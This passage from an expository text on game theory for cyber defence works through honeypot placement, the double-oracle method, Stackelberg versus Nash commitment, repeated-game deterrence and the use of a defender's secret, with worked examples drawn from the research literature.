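- the file server and mail server with probability 4/17.

For longer lists, the owner can use a simple procedure called comb sampling. The owner lays the coverages end to end along a line of length k, picks a random point in the first unit, and protects the targets at that point and at every one-unit step after it. No target takes up more than one unit, so none is picked twice.

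In random games with five resources, the best earlier algorithm, which listed every placement, ran out of memory beyond 20 targets. ORIGAMI solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 resources in seconds. In a single trial on 2009 hardware, it solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 resources in 1.51 hours. These games didn't have to be zero-sum, but covering a target always had to help the defender and hurt the attacker if the attack came there.

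### When coverage probabilities aren't enough

The shortcut can fail if a resource covers several targets at once. Kiekintveld and colleagues give the example of one air marshal who can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. The marshal cannot cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering flight 2, even though the coverages of flights 1 and 3 add up to one.

It can also fail when the attacker follows a path and the first capture ends the attack. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a small network, adapted here to use honeypots. Three links lead from the internet to a web server, and one leads from the server to a database. The attacker picks one target, gaining 1 for the web server or 2 for the database, and the defender places two honeypots on the links.

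An earlier method called RANGER estimates the chance of a capture by adding the coverage of the links along the attacker's path. Its solution puts coverage of 3/5 on each of the three outer links and 1/5 on the inner one. By its estimate, an attacker heading for the database is caught with probability 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, and the expected gain from attacking either target is 0.4.

But when one honeypot is on the inner link, the other has to be on one of the outer links. An attacker who takes that outer link would run into both, and the second honeypot adds nothing. The real chance of a capture on the way to the database is at most 11/15 if the attacker picks an outer link at random, and the attacker gains at least 0.53. The best possible defence holds the attacker to 4/9, or 0.44. (Jain and colleagues put the attacker's gain against RANGER at 0.8 or more in this example, but their own formula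 for a database of any value gives 0.53.)

The problem gets worse as the database becomes more valuable. If it is worth H instead of 2, the attacker gains at least H/4 times as much against RANGER as against the best defence, or at least 25 times as much when H = 100. On road maps of southern Mumbai with 45 intersections, RANGER gave a suboptimal answer in 90 percent of trials, and its average exploitability was 215 in games where the average target was worth 500.

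### Growing a small table

When the full table is too large and coverage probabilities don't capture the payoffs, a defender can start with a small part of the table and add to it. This is the double-oracle method. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a player's best response among all of that player's actions, including the ones that aren't in the small table yet. The method works as follows:

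1. Choose a few placements and a few attacks to start with.
2. Solve the small table by linear programming, which gives odds for both sides.
3. Find the attacker's best response to the defender's odds, out of all possible attacks.
4. Find the defender's best response to the attacker's odds, out of all possible placements.
5. If either response does better than the odds from step 2, add it to the table and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

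In the four-server network, starting with the honeypot on the database and an attack on the database, the method takes five rounds.

| Round | Placements in table | Attacks in table | Value of small table | What gets added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database | Database | 0 | Attack on file server, gaining 8 |
| 2 | Database | Database, file | 8 | Honeypot on file server, cutting the loss to 0 |
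| 3 | Database, file | Database, file | 4.44 | Attack on mail server, gaining 5 |
| 4 | Database, file | Database, file, mail | 5 | Honeypot on mail server, cutting the loss to 0 |
| 5 | Database, file, mail | Database, file, mail | 4.71 | Nothing |

The table never includes the test server. This saves little work here, but in a large network the table could leave out nearly all placements and attacks.

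The stopping rule is correct because the two sets of odds form a Nash equilibrium when neither side has a better reply anywhere in the full game. The method must eventually stop, because in the worst case it adds every placement and every attack and ends up with the full table.

A defender can also stop early. The attacker's best response in step 3 gives an upper limit on V, and the defender's best response in step 4 gives a lower limit. After round 3 above, V must lie between 4.44 and 5, so the defender's odds at that point have an exploitability of at most 0.56. Jain and colleagues ran the method on an artificial network with 50 nodes and two defensive resources. The method took about 310 rounds to find the exact equilibrium, but about 210 to get within 1 percent of the largest possible payoff.

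Their main test was inspired by the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, after which the police began setting up checkpoints on the city's roads. The attacker travels from the coast to a target, and the defender chooses which streets to block. These are the running times on a standard desktop computer of the time:

| Intersections | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
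| 45 | 0.9 seconds | 6 seconds | 23 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 129 | 7 seconds | 33 seconds | 8 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 252 | 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 34 minutes | 9.5 hours |

The largest of these games has about 10¹⁰ placements and at least 10¹² paths, so no computer could store its table. Nine and a half hours is acceptable for a checkpoint plan that will last a month, but not for a network whose layout changes every day.

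Most of the running time goes into finding best responses rather than solving the small tables. Jain and colleagues prove that both best-response problems are NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for either one could be used to solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time. Some papers make stronger claims about running times by assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, so those claims are no longer supported. NP-hardness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time.

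The number of rounds is harder to predict. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) recommends the method for games whose equilibrium uses relatively few actions, and *Contested Route Planning* (2025) notes that this is often true of route-planning and patrolling games on real maps. In the 20-node network in *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks*, the defender's equilibrium strategy also uses only three of the ten placements. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that the method often stops early in practice, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that in some games with several stages the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

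### Games that are not zero-sum

Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium when the two sides' payoffs don't sum to zero, but there may be several, with very different payoffs. Suppose an attacker has encrypted a database worth 10 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. The owner offers a ransom of 2 or 8, and at the same time the attacker demands 2 or 8. If the offer is lower than the demand, the attacker destroys the data. If the offer is higher, they settle on 5.

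| Owner's payoff, attacker's payoff | Attacker demands 2 | Attacker demands 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner offers 2 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Owner offers 8 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |

If the owner offers 2 and the attacker demands 2, they are in equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing its choice alone. The same is true if the owner offers 8 and the attacker demands 8. In a third equilibrium, the owner offers 2 with probability 3/5 and the attacker demands 2 with probability 2/5. Each side's expected payoff is then 3.2, and the attacker destroys the data 36 percent of the time.

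In this game, an owner who finds the equilibrium worth 8 may offer 2, while an attacker who finds the other fixed equilibrium demands 8. Both then get nothing, even though each has played an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in a zero-sum game. Even if there are several equilibria, any of the defender's equilibrium strategies gives V against any of the attacker's, so the owner of the four servers doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

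Equilibria are also harder to find when the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the defender can calculate their best odds without working out the attacker's, because they only need to limit the damage from every attack. In other games, the two sets of odds depend on each other. The defender's odds must leave the attacker indifferent between the attacks they use, and the attacker's odds must do the same for the defender's placements. If we know which actions each side uses, we can find the odds by solving linear equations. But with 20 actions on each side, each player could be using any of more than a million sets of actions.

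Finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a general method that finds one in polynomial time. Hidden information adds difficulty. In Durkota and colleagues' honeypot model, the attacker is unsure which network they are looking at, and finding either the attacker's best plan or the defender's strategy is NP-hard.

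Many honeypot games avoid the worst of this difficulty. If there is one attacker who picks one target, and covering the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, ORIGAMI can find the coverage from the attacker's payoffs alone. This shortcut doesn't work with several types of attacker, because a thief and a spy, for example, would rank the same servers differently.

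## Does it matter whether the attacker can observe the defence first?

The methods in the previous section assume that both sides choose at the same moment. In a leader-follower model, the attacker knows how likely the defender is to protect each target before choosing what to do. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the usual argument for this model. The defender must act every day, while the attacker can wait and watch. After enough days, the attacker knows how often the defender protects each target, though not which one the defender is protecting today.

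In the zero-sum networks from earlier sections, knowing the odds gave the attacker no advantage over a defender who played the equilibrium. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, prove the same for a zero-sum game in which intruders pick routes past hidden sensors. Showing the attacker the odds can change the outcome only when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

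### How commitment can pay

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) shows the effect with a small game in which the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column.

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose simultaneously, the leader plays top, which gives the leader 1 more than bottom whichever column the follower chooses. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to bottom and the follower sees this, the follower plays right and the leader gets 2.

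The leader does better still with a mixture. Let p be the probability that the leader plays bottom. The follower expects 1 − p from left and p from right, so right is a best response once p reaches 1/2. The leader then gets 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p, which reaches its maximum of 2.5 at p = 1/2.

At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent between the columns. The standard definition, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is mostly a convenience, since p = 0.51 gives the leader 2.49 without that assumption. If ties went against the leader, there would be no best commitment, because the leader could get as close to 2.5 as they liked but would get only 0.5 at p = 1/2.

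The leader needs a way to make the commitment credible. Once the follower has settled on right, top gives the leader 3 and bottom only 2, so the leader is tempted to stop playing bottom. In the repeated setting, the leader's reputation prevents this, because a follower who keeps watching would notice.

The ability to commit to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can always commit to their Nash equilibrium strategy, and the follower's best response will then give the leader at least the equilibrium payoff.

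The same thing happens with honeypots when a capture has some value of its own. In the two-server game where each capture is worth 1 to the defender, the defender covers the database with probability 3/4 at the Nash equilibrium and loses an average of 1/3 a day. If the attacker can see the odds, the defender can lower the database's coverage to 0.74. The attacker then expects 0.78 from the database and 0.74 from the mail server, so it attacks the database every day. The honeypot is usually there, so the defender's average loss falls to 0.04.

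### When the same odds work either way

The owner's odds barely changed in that example. Korzhyk and colleagues, who presented an earlier version of the paper in 2010, prove that this is typical of a large class of games. In their security games, the attacker hits one target, and covering that target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Each defensive resource covers a schedule, meaning a set of targets that it protects together. The theorem requires that

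- if a resource can cover a schedule, it can also cover every subset of that schedule.

Under this condition, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. A honeypot that sits on one server at a time satisfies it as long as the owner can switch the honeypot off.

The proof first replaces the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. The defender's gain from covering a target is the probability of an attack there times the difference coverage makes to the defender's payoff from that attack. The new payoffs change these differences, but rescaling the attack probabilities cancels the change. The defender's equilibrium strategies are therefore the same in both games, and they are exactly the strategies that reduce the attacker's best payoff to its minimum, E.

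Suppose that some Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than E. The defender could start with a strategy that leaves the attacker with E, then remove coverage from the targets the attacker liked best under the Stackelberg strategy until attacking any of them would give the attacker slightly more than E. The attacker would still choose among those targets, but all of them would have more coverage than under the Stackelberg strategy. The defender would be better off, so the Stackelberg strategy can't have been the best commitment. This argument needs the condition on schedules because the defender has to remove coverage from one target without changing the coverage of the others.

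In the zero-sum version of the game, the defender also doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing. Unlike in the ransom game, any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker, a property called interchangeability. This holds even without the condition on schedules.

Interchangeability doesn't determine the defender's payoff. Korzhyk and colleagues give a two-target game in which the defender's only equilibrium strategy is always to cover the first target. The defender gets 1 if the attacker always attacks that target, but 2/3 if the attacker attacks the second target a third of the time. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the defender can't bring about the better one unless the attacker can observe the defence.

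### Where the equivalence fails

Air marshals have to fly complete tours, so they can't drop one flight from a schedule. A network sensor can have a similar constraint. In an example adapted from Korzhyk and colleagues, the owner has one sensor, which can monitor either servers 1 and 2 or servers 3 and 4.

| Payoff if watched / unwatched | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
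| Attacker | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

Let q be the probability that the sensor watches servers 1 and 2. The attacker expects 5 − 3q from server 1 and 4 − q from server 2, and never prefers the other two. The defender much prefers an attack on server 1, and an attacker who knows q will attack it as long as q is at most 1/2. The defender's best commitment is therefore q = 1/2, which gives the defender 9.5.

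If the attacker can't see the defender's probabilities, the defender has no reason to watch servers that nobody attacks. The sensor stays on servers 1 and 2, the attacker chooses server 2, and the defender gets −2. If the sensor could also watch server 2 alone, the defender would watch both servers with probability 2/3 and only server 2 with probability 1/3. This is both a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy, so the two would no longer conflict.

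An owner who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching has to weigh the two mistakes. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest modelling the uncertainty as a probability that the attacker sees the odds. In the sensor example, suppose an attacker who sees nothing always tries server 2. Choosing q = 1/2 then lowers the owner's payoff by 0.5 if the attacker isn't watching and raises it by 11.5 if they are, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of being watched is above 1 in 24. When a strategy is both Stackelberg and Nash, the owner doesn't need to know this probability, because the strategy is part of an equilibrium whatever the probability is.

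The equivalence can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once. Suppose the defender loses 11 when one server is attacked, or 10 if it is covered, and loses 3 when either of two others is attacked, or nothing if it is covered. Covering the first server barely reduces the damage from an attack, but it may lead an attacker who knows how often it is covered to attack the others instead. With one defensive resource, two simultaneous attacks and the attacker payoffs that Korzhyk and colleagues chose, a defender who commits to the best strategy covers the first server two-thirds of the time and loses 5. A defender who plays the Nash strategy never covers it and loses 12.5.

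Simulations covered 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy was generally also a Nash strategy in more than 94 percent of games, even when the condition on schedules failed. Exceptions were much more common with two or three attacks.

### When the attacker sees only part of the defence

An attacker may be able to see some of the defender's choices but not others, such as uniformed guards but not plainclothes ones. Conitzer models this by sorting the defender's actions into groups that look the same from outside. The defender can build a reputation for how often they use each group, but not for what they do within it. In this example, the defender picks the row:

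| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker sees nothing, the defender plays a, which gives it the highest payoff whatever the attacker does. The attacker replies with B, and the defender gets 2. If the attacker can distinguish every row, the defender can commit to playing a and b half the time each and get 6.5.

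Now suppose that a looks like b, and c looks like d. A promise to play b is worthless, since the defender could secretly play a instead. The best the defender can do is play a and d half the time each, while the attacker mixes A and B equally, which gives the defender 3.5. The attacker has to play B at least half the time, because otherwise the defender would secretly swap d for c.

A little more or less visibility can make a large difference. Conitzer constructs games in which making any two actions look alike destroys nearly all the value of commitment, and others in which any visible difference at all secures nearly all of it. In random games, most of the benefit came from the step from one group to two. (Those experiments used a version of the model in which a trusted mediator sends each side private recommendations.)

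Observations can also be wrong. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, describes a result by the economist Kyle Bagwell about leaders who commit to a single action. If the follower has any chance of misreading the action, the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one from the simultaneous game. In the first game above, a follower who is certain that the leader plays bottom would dismiss any sign of top as a misreading, so the leader could switch to top without changing the follower's response. But when misreadings are rare enough, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader almost always plays the Stackelberg action.

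An attacker who finds out today's placement is more dangerous. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) notes that the security systems then in use were designed on the assumption that this never happened, although an insider or a scouting visit could reveal the placement. In the original two-server game, an attacker who knows the placement gains 1.5 on average against the equilibrium odds, while one who doesn't gains 0.75. If the honeypot always sits on the database, either attacker gains 1. The owner therefore loses less by always putting it there than by randomising if the placement leaks more than one day in three.

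### Can attackers learn a honeypot's odds?

A honeypot is meant to look like an ordinary server, so an attacker watching the network from outside can't tell where it is, whereas anyone driving past an airport can see its checkpoints. If the disguise is perfect, all placements belong to one group in Conitzer's model, and the owner can do no better than the best Nash equilibrium. The owner can still build a reputation for what attackers can see, such as the number of machines on the network. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) makes a similar point about physical security, where attackers often do little surveillance or face defences they can't see.

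Honeypots in use are imperfectly disguised. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypot research, describes a study that used 20 signatures of default responses to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. The search engine Shodan scores how likely a device is to be a honeypot, and *WiP* (2024) cites a study of industrial decoys in which 70.3 percent of the devices Shodan flagged were honeypots. Another study found 17 copies of a decoy fuel-tank gauge, and Shodan's score identified 9 of them. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners probably mistake some decoys for real devices and some real devices for decoys.

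An attacker who recognises a decoy once learns only where it is now. To learn the odds of each placement, they have to recognise it again each time the defender moves it, without setting off an alert. But an attacker who can do that reliably doesn't need the odds, because they can check the current placement and avoid it. The case in which the attacker knows the odds but not the current placement therefore seems rather narrow for honeypots.

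Even if the attacker could collect such sightings safely, they would need a long time to learn the odds precisely. In the game where captures are worth 1, luring the attacker to the database beats the Nash equilibrium only if coverage is between 2/3 and 3/4. If the owner chose 0.70, the attacker would need about 330 daily sightings to tell that from 0.75 with 95 percent confidence, and few networks stay the same for that long.

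Knowing how often each link is covered may not be enough for the attacker either. Lin and colleagues give an example in which an intruder chooses between two links, labelled 0 and 1, and then between two more with the same labels. The defender covers both 1 links on half the days and both 0 links on the other half. Each link is open half the time, but an intruder who takes 0 and then 1 never gets through. The attacker has to know which links the defender covers together, and even then, finding the best route is NP-hard in general.

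The owner could announce that it uses honeypots. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran a pilot with 121 organisations and found that 90 percent preferred not to advertise their decoys. The centre also reported some evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses decoys. Announcing them may therefore deter attackers, but it isn't Stackelberg commitment, because an attacker can't check any odds the owner announces.

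For one honeypot and one attacker who picks a single server, the owner can use the equilibrium odds without knowing whether the attacker can observe the defence first. This is less certain in larger models. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* assumes that attackers partly observe the defender's strategy, and cites the 2010 version of the equivalence theorem when discussing what happens if they don't. But the theorem covers a single attacker with known payoffs and one target, while the honeypot model has several attackers of uncertain type, each following a path through the network.

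## What changes when the same round is played many times?

An owner who moves a honeypot every morning for a year plays the same game 365 times, and the attacker may remember every round. In a zero-sum game whose payoffs both sides know, that memory does not help the attacker. Repetition matters when the two sides share some interests, or when one side has a secret that its actions could reveal.

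### Repeating the equilibrium of one round

Let x* be the defender's equilibrium odds in a zero-sum stage game with value V, and let y* be the attacker's. Each day the defender draws a placement from x*, independently of everything that has happened so far. The attacker has seen some history h and can use it in any way to choose today's attack. But h has no effect on today's draw, so the attacker still faces the odds x*, and

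expected gain today, given h ≤ V.

This holds for every possible history, so the attacker's expected gain is at most V on each day and on average over any number of days. The same bound holds with discounting, because the weights on the days add up to one.

The attacker can likewise expect at least V a day, whatever the defender does, by drawing from y* independently each day. Neither side can guarantee a better result, so the value of the repeated game is V a day, however long it lasts.

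When the defender uses the equilibrium odds in the two-server network, the attacker's choice of server affects how much their gain varies, but not their expected gain. Over 100 days, the standard deviation of their total gain is about 13 if they always try the database and about 4 if they always try the mail server.

The owner has to draw each day's placement independently, because correct coverage alone isn't enough. Suppose the owner puts the honeypot on the database for three days, on the mail server for the fourth, and then starts again. The database has its correct coverage of 3/4, but an attacker who spots the cycle collects 1, 1, 1 and 3, which averages 1.5 a day, twice the value of the game. Shuffling the order within each block of four days helps only partly. Once the honeypot has been on the mail server, an attacker who sees past placements knows it will be on the database for the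 rest of the block, and can average 1.125 a day.

To exploit a weak attacker as well, the defender needs a learning rule, the subject of the next section.

### When threats can hold an attacker back

In a game that isn't zero-sum, playing a stage equilibrium every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, but there may be many others. Suppose an intruder can mount either a restrained attack that copies a few files or a full attack, and the defender can either run routine monitoring or pay for intensive monitoring.

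| Defender's payoff, attacker's payoff | Restrained attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Intensive monitoring | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A single round is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Intensive monitoring is better for the defender whatever the attacker does, and a full attack is better for the attacker whatever the defender does. Each therefore gets a payoff of 1, although another outcome would give each of them 3.

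If the round repeats, each side can threaten the other. They start with routine monitoring and restrained attacks, and continue as long as neither has broken the pattern. After any breach, they switch to intensive monitoring and full attacks forever. Let the discount factor δ be the weight of tomorrow's payoff relative to today's, which is 1 − λ in the earlier notation. An attacker who stays restrained gets a total of 3/(1 − δ). One who breaks the pattern gets 5 today and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is worthwhile if

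3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The defender's payoffs mirror the attacker's, so the same condition keeps the defender from stepping up the monitoring. The threshold rises with the payoff from a full attack. If a full attack against routine monitoring were worth 21 instead of 5, restraint would require δ ≥ 0.9. The threat is therefore weakest against an intruder who could steal everything of value in one attack.

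The folk theorem generalises this example. It got its name because game theorists believed it in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof, and Robert Aumann gave a precise and general one in 1959. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives the version for infinitely many rounds and long-run average payoffs. A pair of average payoffs is an equilibrium outcome exactly when

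- some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it, and
- each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the other can force on them.

That minimum is 1 for both players in the monitoring game. Under the theorem, they can therefore get 3 each, 1 each, or very unequal payoffs. For example, the defender could run intensive monitoring every other round while the attacker always stays restrained, so that the defender averages 4 and the attacker 1.5. The attacker accepts this because a full attack would reduce its payoff to 1 in every later round, which is enough to deter it when δ is 0.85 or more.

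In a zero-sum game, the theorem adds no new equilibrium payoffs. The attacker must get at least V, and the defender must lose no more than V. Since the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, both must equal V.

A threat also has to be credible. In the monitoring game it is, because intensive monitoring and a full attack are best responses to each other. *War and Peace* (Aumann, 2005) discusses a harder case. Rowena can give herself and Colin 10 each, or take 100 and leave him 1. Colin can punish her by reducing both payoffs to zero, but this costs him money too, so Rowena may doubt that he would do it forever. His threat becomes credible if he punishes her only until her greed has become unprofitable, and she punishes him if he fails to do so. With threats of this kind, the folk theorem still holds when every punishment has to be credible.

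Both sides must also be unsure when the game will end. If they know which round is last, the attacker has nothing to lose by attacking fully in that round. The defender expects this, so it has no reason to reward restraint in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

### Why the folk theorem predicts little in cyber defence

So far, we have assumed that each side sees immediately when the other breaks the pattern. But a network owner may miss a full attack or discover it late. If the owner notices each full attack with probability q and otherwise sees nothing unusual, restraint requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If the owner always finds out, but only k rounds after the first full attack began, restraint requires δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

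| What the owner notices | Lowest δ at which restraint is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Every full attack, at once | 0.50 |
| Half of full attacks | 0.67 |
| One full attack in ten | 0.91 |
| Every full attack, 30 rounds late | 0.98 |

False alarms lower both sides' payoffs even if nobody breaks the pattern. Suppose both sides see every alarm, and each round has a 1 in 20 chance of a false one that sets off the permanent punishment. With δ = 0.95, each side's discounted average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.

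More general results also show that patience isn't enough without good information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that players' patience and the precision of their monitoring together limit how strong their incentives can be. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers equilibria that hold at every discount factor close enough to one. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, players in such equilibria play the stage equilibrium in every round if each sees only private, noisy signals that are independent of the other's once the actions are fixed. An owner with private logs and an intruder with private scans are probably closer to this case than to one in which both see everything.

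The owner also has to know whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender who may retaliate against any of several possible attackers. They give examples of three kinds of mistake:

- The defender may miss an attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site for over a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, engineers and saboteurs.
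- The defender may blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, American investigators at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
- The defender may see an attack where there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

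These mistakes also make each attacker bolder when others attack more. Suppose two groups each attack on 10 percent of days, never on the same day, and an attack gives no clue about who was behind it. Each is responsible for half the attacks. If the first group starts attacking on 30 percent of days, the second is responsible for only a quarter. The defender is now less likely to retaliate against the second group, so that group has a reason to attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can even weaken deterrence if the additional attacks detected are hard to trace to their source.

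Adding more players makes cooperation harder still. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves that cooperation becomes impossible when the amount of information about each player is much smaller than the discount rate. Many intruders also never return to the same network, so threats about future rounds cannot influence them.

Even when the theorem applies, it allows too many outcomes for a useful forecast. In the monitoring game, these include permanent restraint, permanent full attack and many outcomes in between. States that spy on each other for decades may reach some tacit understanding, but the payoffs alone don't determine which one. According to *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), security researchers use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to model organisations sharing threat intelligence and network nodes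 forwarding each other's traffic. These players know who their partners are and expect to deal with them again. The paper's attacker-defender example, by contrast, is a zero-sum game.

### When the defender has a secret

*Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games* (Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi, 2020) mentions the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British intelligence has broken the German Enigma code but decides not to act on some of what it learns. Acting on every message would have shown the Germans that their code was no longer safe. Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of such situations in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

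A honeypot can give away a secret in the same way. Suppose an owner has two servers that look the same from outside, one holding the real database and the other a dummy. The attacker initially thinks each is equally likely to be the dummy. Each day the owner runs the honeypot software on one of them. The software catches any intruder on the dummy, because nobody else has a reason to connect, but it catches nobody on the real server, because an intruder there looks like an ordinary user. The owner gains 1 and the attacker loses 1 for each capture, and every other outcome counts as 0.

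| Owner's gain | A is the dummy: attacker enters A / enters B | B is the dummy: attacker enters A / enters B |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot on A | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Honeypot on B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These payoffs come from an example in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018). If there is only one day, the owner should run the honeypot on the dummy. The attacker has to guess, so the owner gains 1/2 on average.

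Suppose the servers keep their roles forever, and each evening the attacker finds out where the honeypot was. An owner who always runs it on the dummy still gains 1/2 on the first day, but then the attacker knows which server is real and always enters it, so the owner gains nothing more. If the owner instead tosses a fair coin each day to place the honeypot, the attacker learns nothing about which server is real. Whichever server the attacker enters has a 1/2 chance of being the dummy and a 1/2 chance of holding the honeypot, so the owner gains 1/4 a day on average. Over 100 days that comes to 25, compared with 1/2 for the owner who always runs the honeypot on the dummy.

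In the model, the attacker sees where the honeypot was but not the payoffs. Conitzer and colleagues point out that an attacker who saw the payoffs could eventually work out the secret from them. It is reasonable to assume the payoffs stay hidden if the dummy contains plausible fake records that take months to check, but less so if an intruder can recognise the dummy as soon as they open it.

### How much of the secret to use

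Aumann and Maschler found the best long-run strategy for any zero-sum game of this kind, where one player knows a fixed secret and both see each other's actions. Let p be the attacker's probability that A is the dummy, and let u(p) be the value of the stage game if the owner ignores the secret. Here

u(p) = p(1 − p),

which is 1/4 when the attacker has no idea, 0.09 when the attacker is 90 percent sure, and zero when the attacker is certain.

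The owner can change p by letting a placement depend on the secret. For example, the owner could run the honeypot on the dummy with probability 3/4 on the first day and ignore the secret afterwards. An attacker who sees it on A raises p from 1/2 to 3/4, and one who sees it on B lowers p to 1/4. By Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs average to the old one. Either way, the owner then gains u(3/4) = u(1/4) = 3/16 a day, less than the 1/4 from revealing nothing.

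In general, the owner can split the attacker's belief into any set of new beliefs that average to p, and earn the corresponding average of u. The highest average the owner can earn this way is cav u(p), where cav u, the concavification of u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that this is the value of the long game. In the dummy-server game, u is already concave, so the owner should reveal nothing.

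The owner can't do better in the long run because the attacker's belief can't keep changing by large amounts. Renault shows that over T days, the average daily change in p is at most 1/(2√T) when p starts at 1/2. That limit is 5 percentage points a day over 100 days and half a point a day over 10,000. When the attacker's belief barely changes, the owner is hardly using the secret.

The attacker can also hold the owner to 1/4 without knowing how the owner uses the secret. Conitzer and colleagues describe a general method based on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell. In the dummy-server game, the attacker keeps two running averages, one of what the owner would have gained if A were the dummy and one for B. If only A's average is above 1/4, the attacker enters B, and vice versa. If both are above 1/4, the attacker enters A with probability

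B's excess / (A's excess + B's excess).

In the long run, neither average stays above 1/4, whatever the owner does.

An owner can sometimes make full use of a secret without being hurt when the attacker learns it. Suppose the honeypot blocks any attack on the server where it runs, and the owner loses 1 only if an unblocked attack hits the real server. The owner can then leave the honeypot on the real server in every round. The attacker soon learns which server is real but can't get in, so the owner loses nothing.

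In some games, the best strategy also reveals part of the secret. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player knows whether the state is a or b and picks the top or bottom row, while the opponent picks one of three columns.

| Informed player's gain | State a: left / middle / right | State b: left / middle / right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 / −2 |
| Bottom | 4 / 0 / −2 | 0 / 4 / 2 |

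If the opponent learns the state, they choose middle in state a and left in state b, and the informed player gets 0. If the informed player ignores the state, the opponent chooses right, and the informed player again averages 0. The informed player does better by choosing a row at random once and keeping it forever, picking top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. An opponent who sees top then thinks state a is 75 percent likely. If the opponent responds to top with left, the informed player averages 3, and if they respond with middle or right, the informed player averages 1. By symmetry, the informed player also averages at least 1 after choosing bottom.

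### What people do with a secret

In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) tested the dummy-server payoffs, multiplied by ten, in a laboratory in Strasbourg. Thirty-three pairs of people played 20 games each, with one to five rounds per game. In a separate control group, neither player knew the state.

| Informed player's average payoff | 1 round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
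| Theory | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Experiment | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Neither player informed | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |

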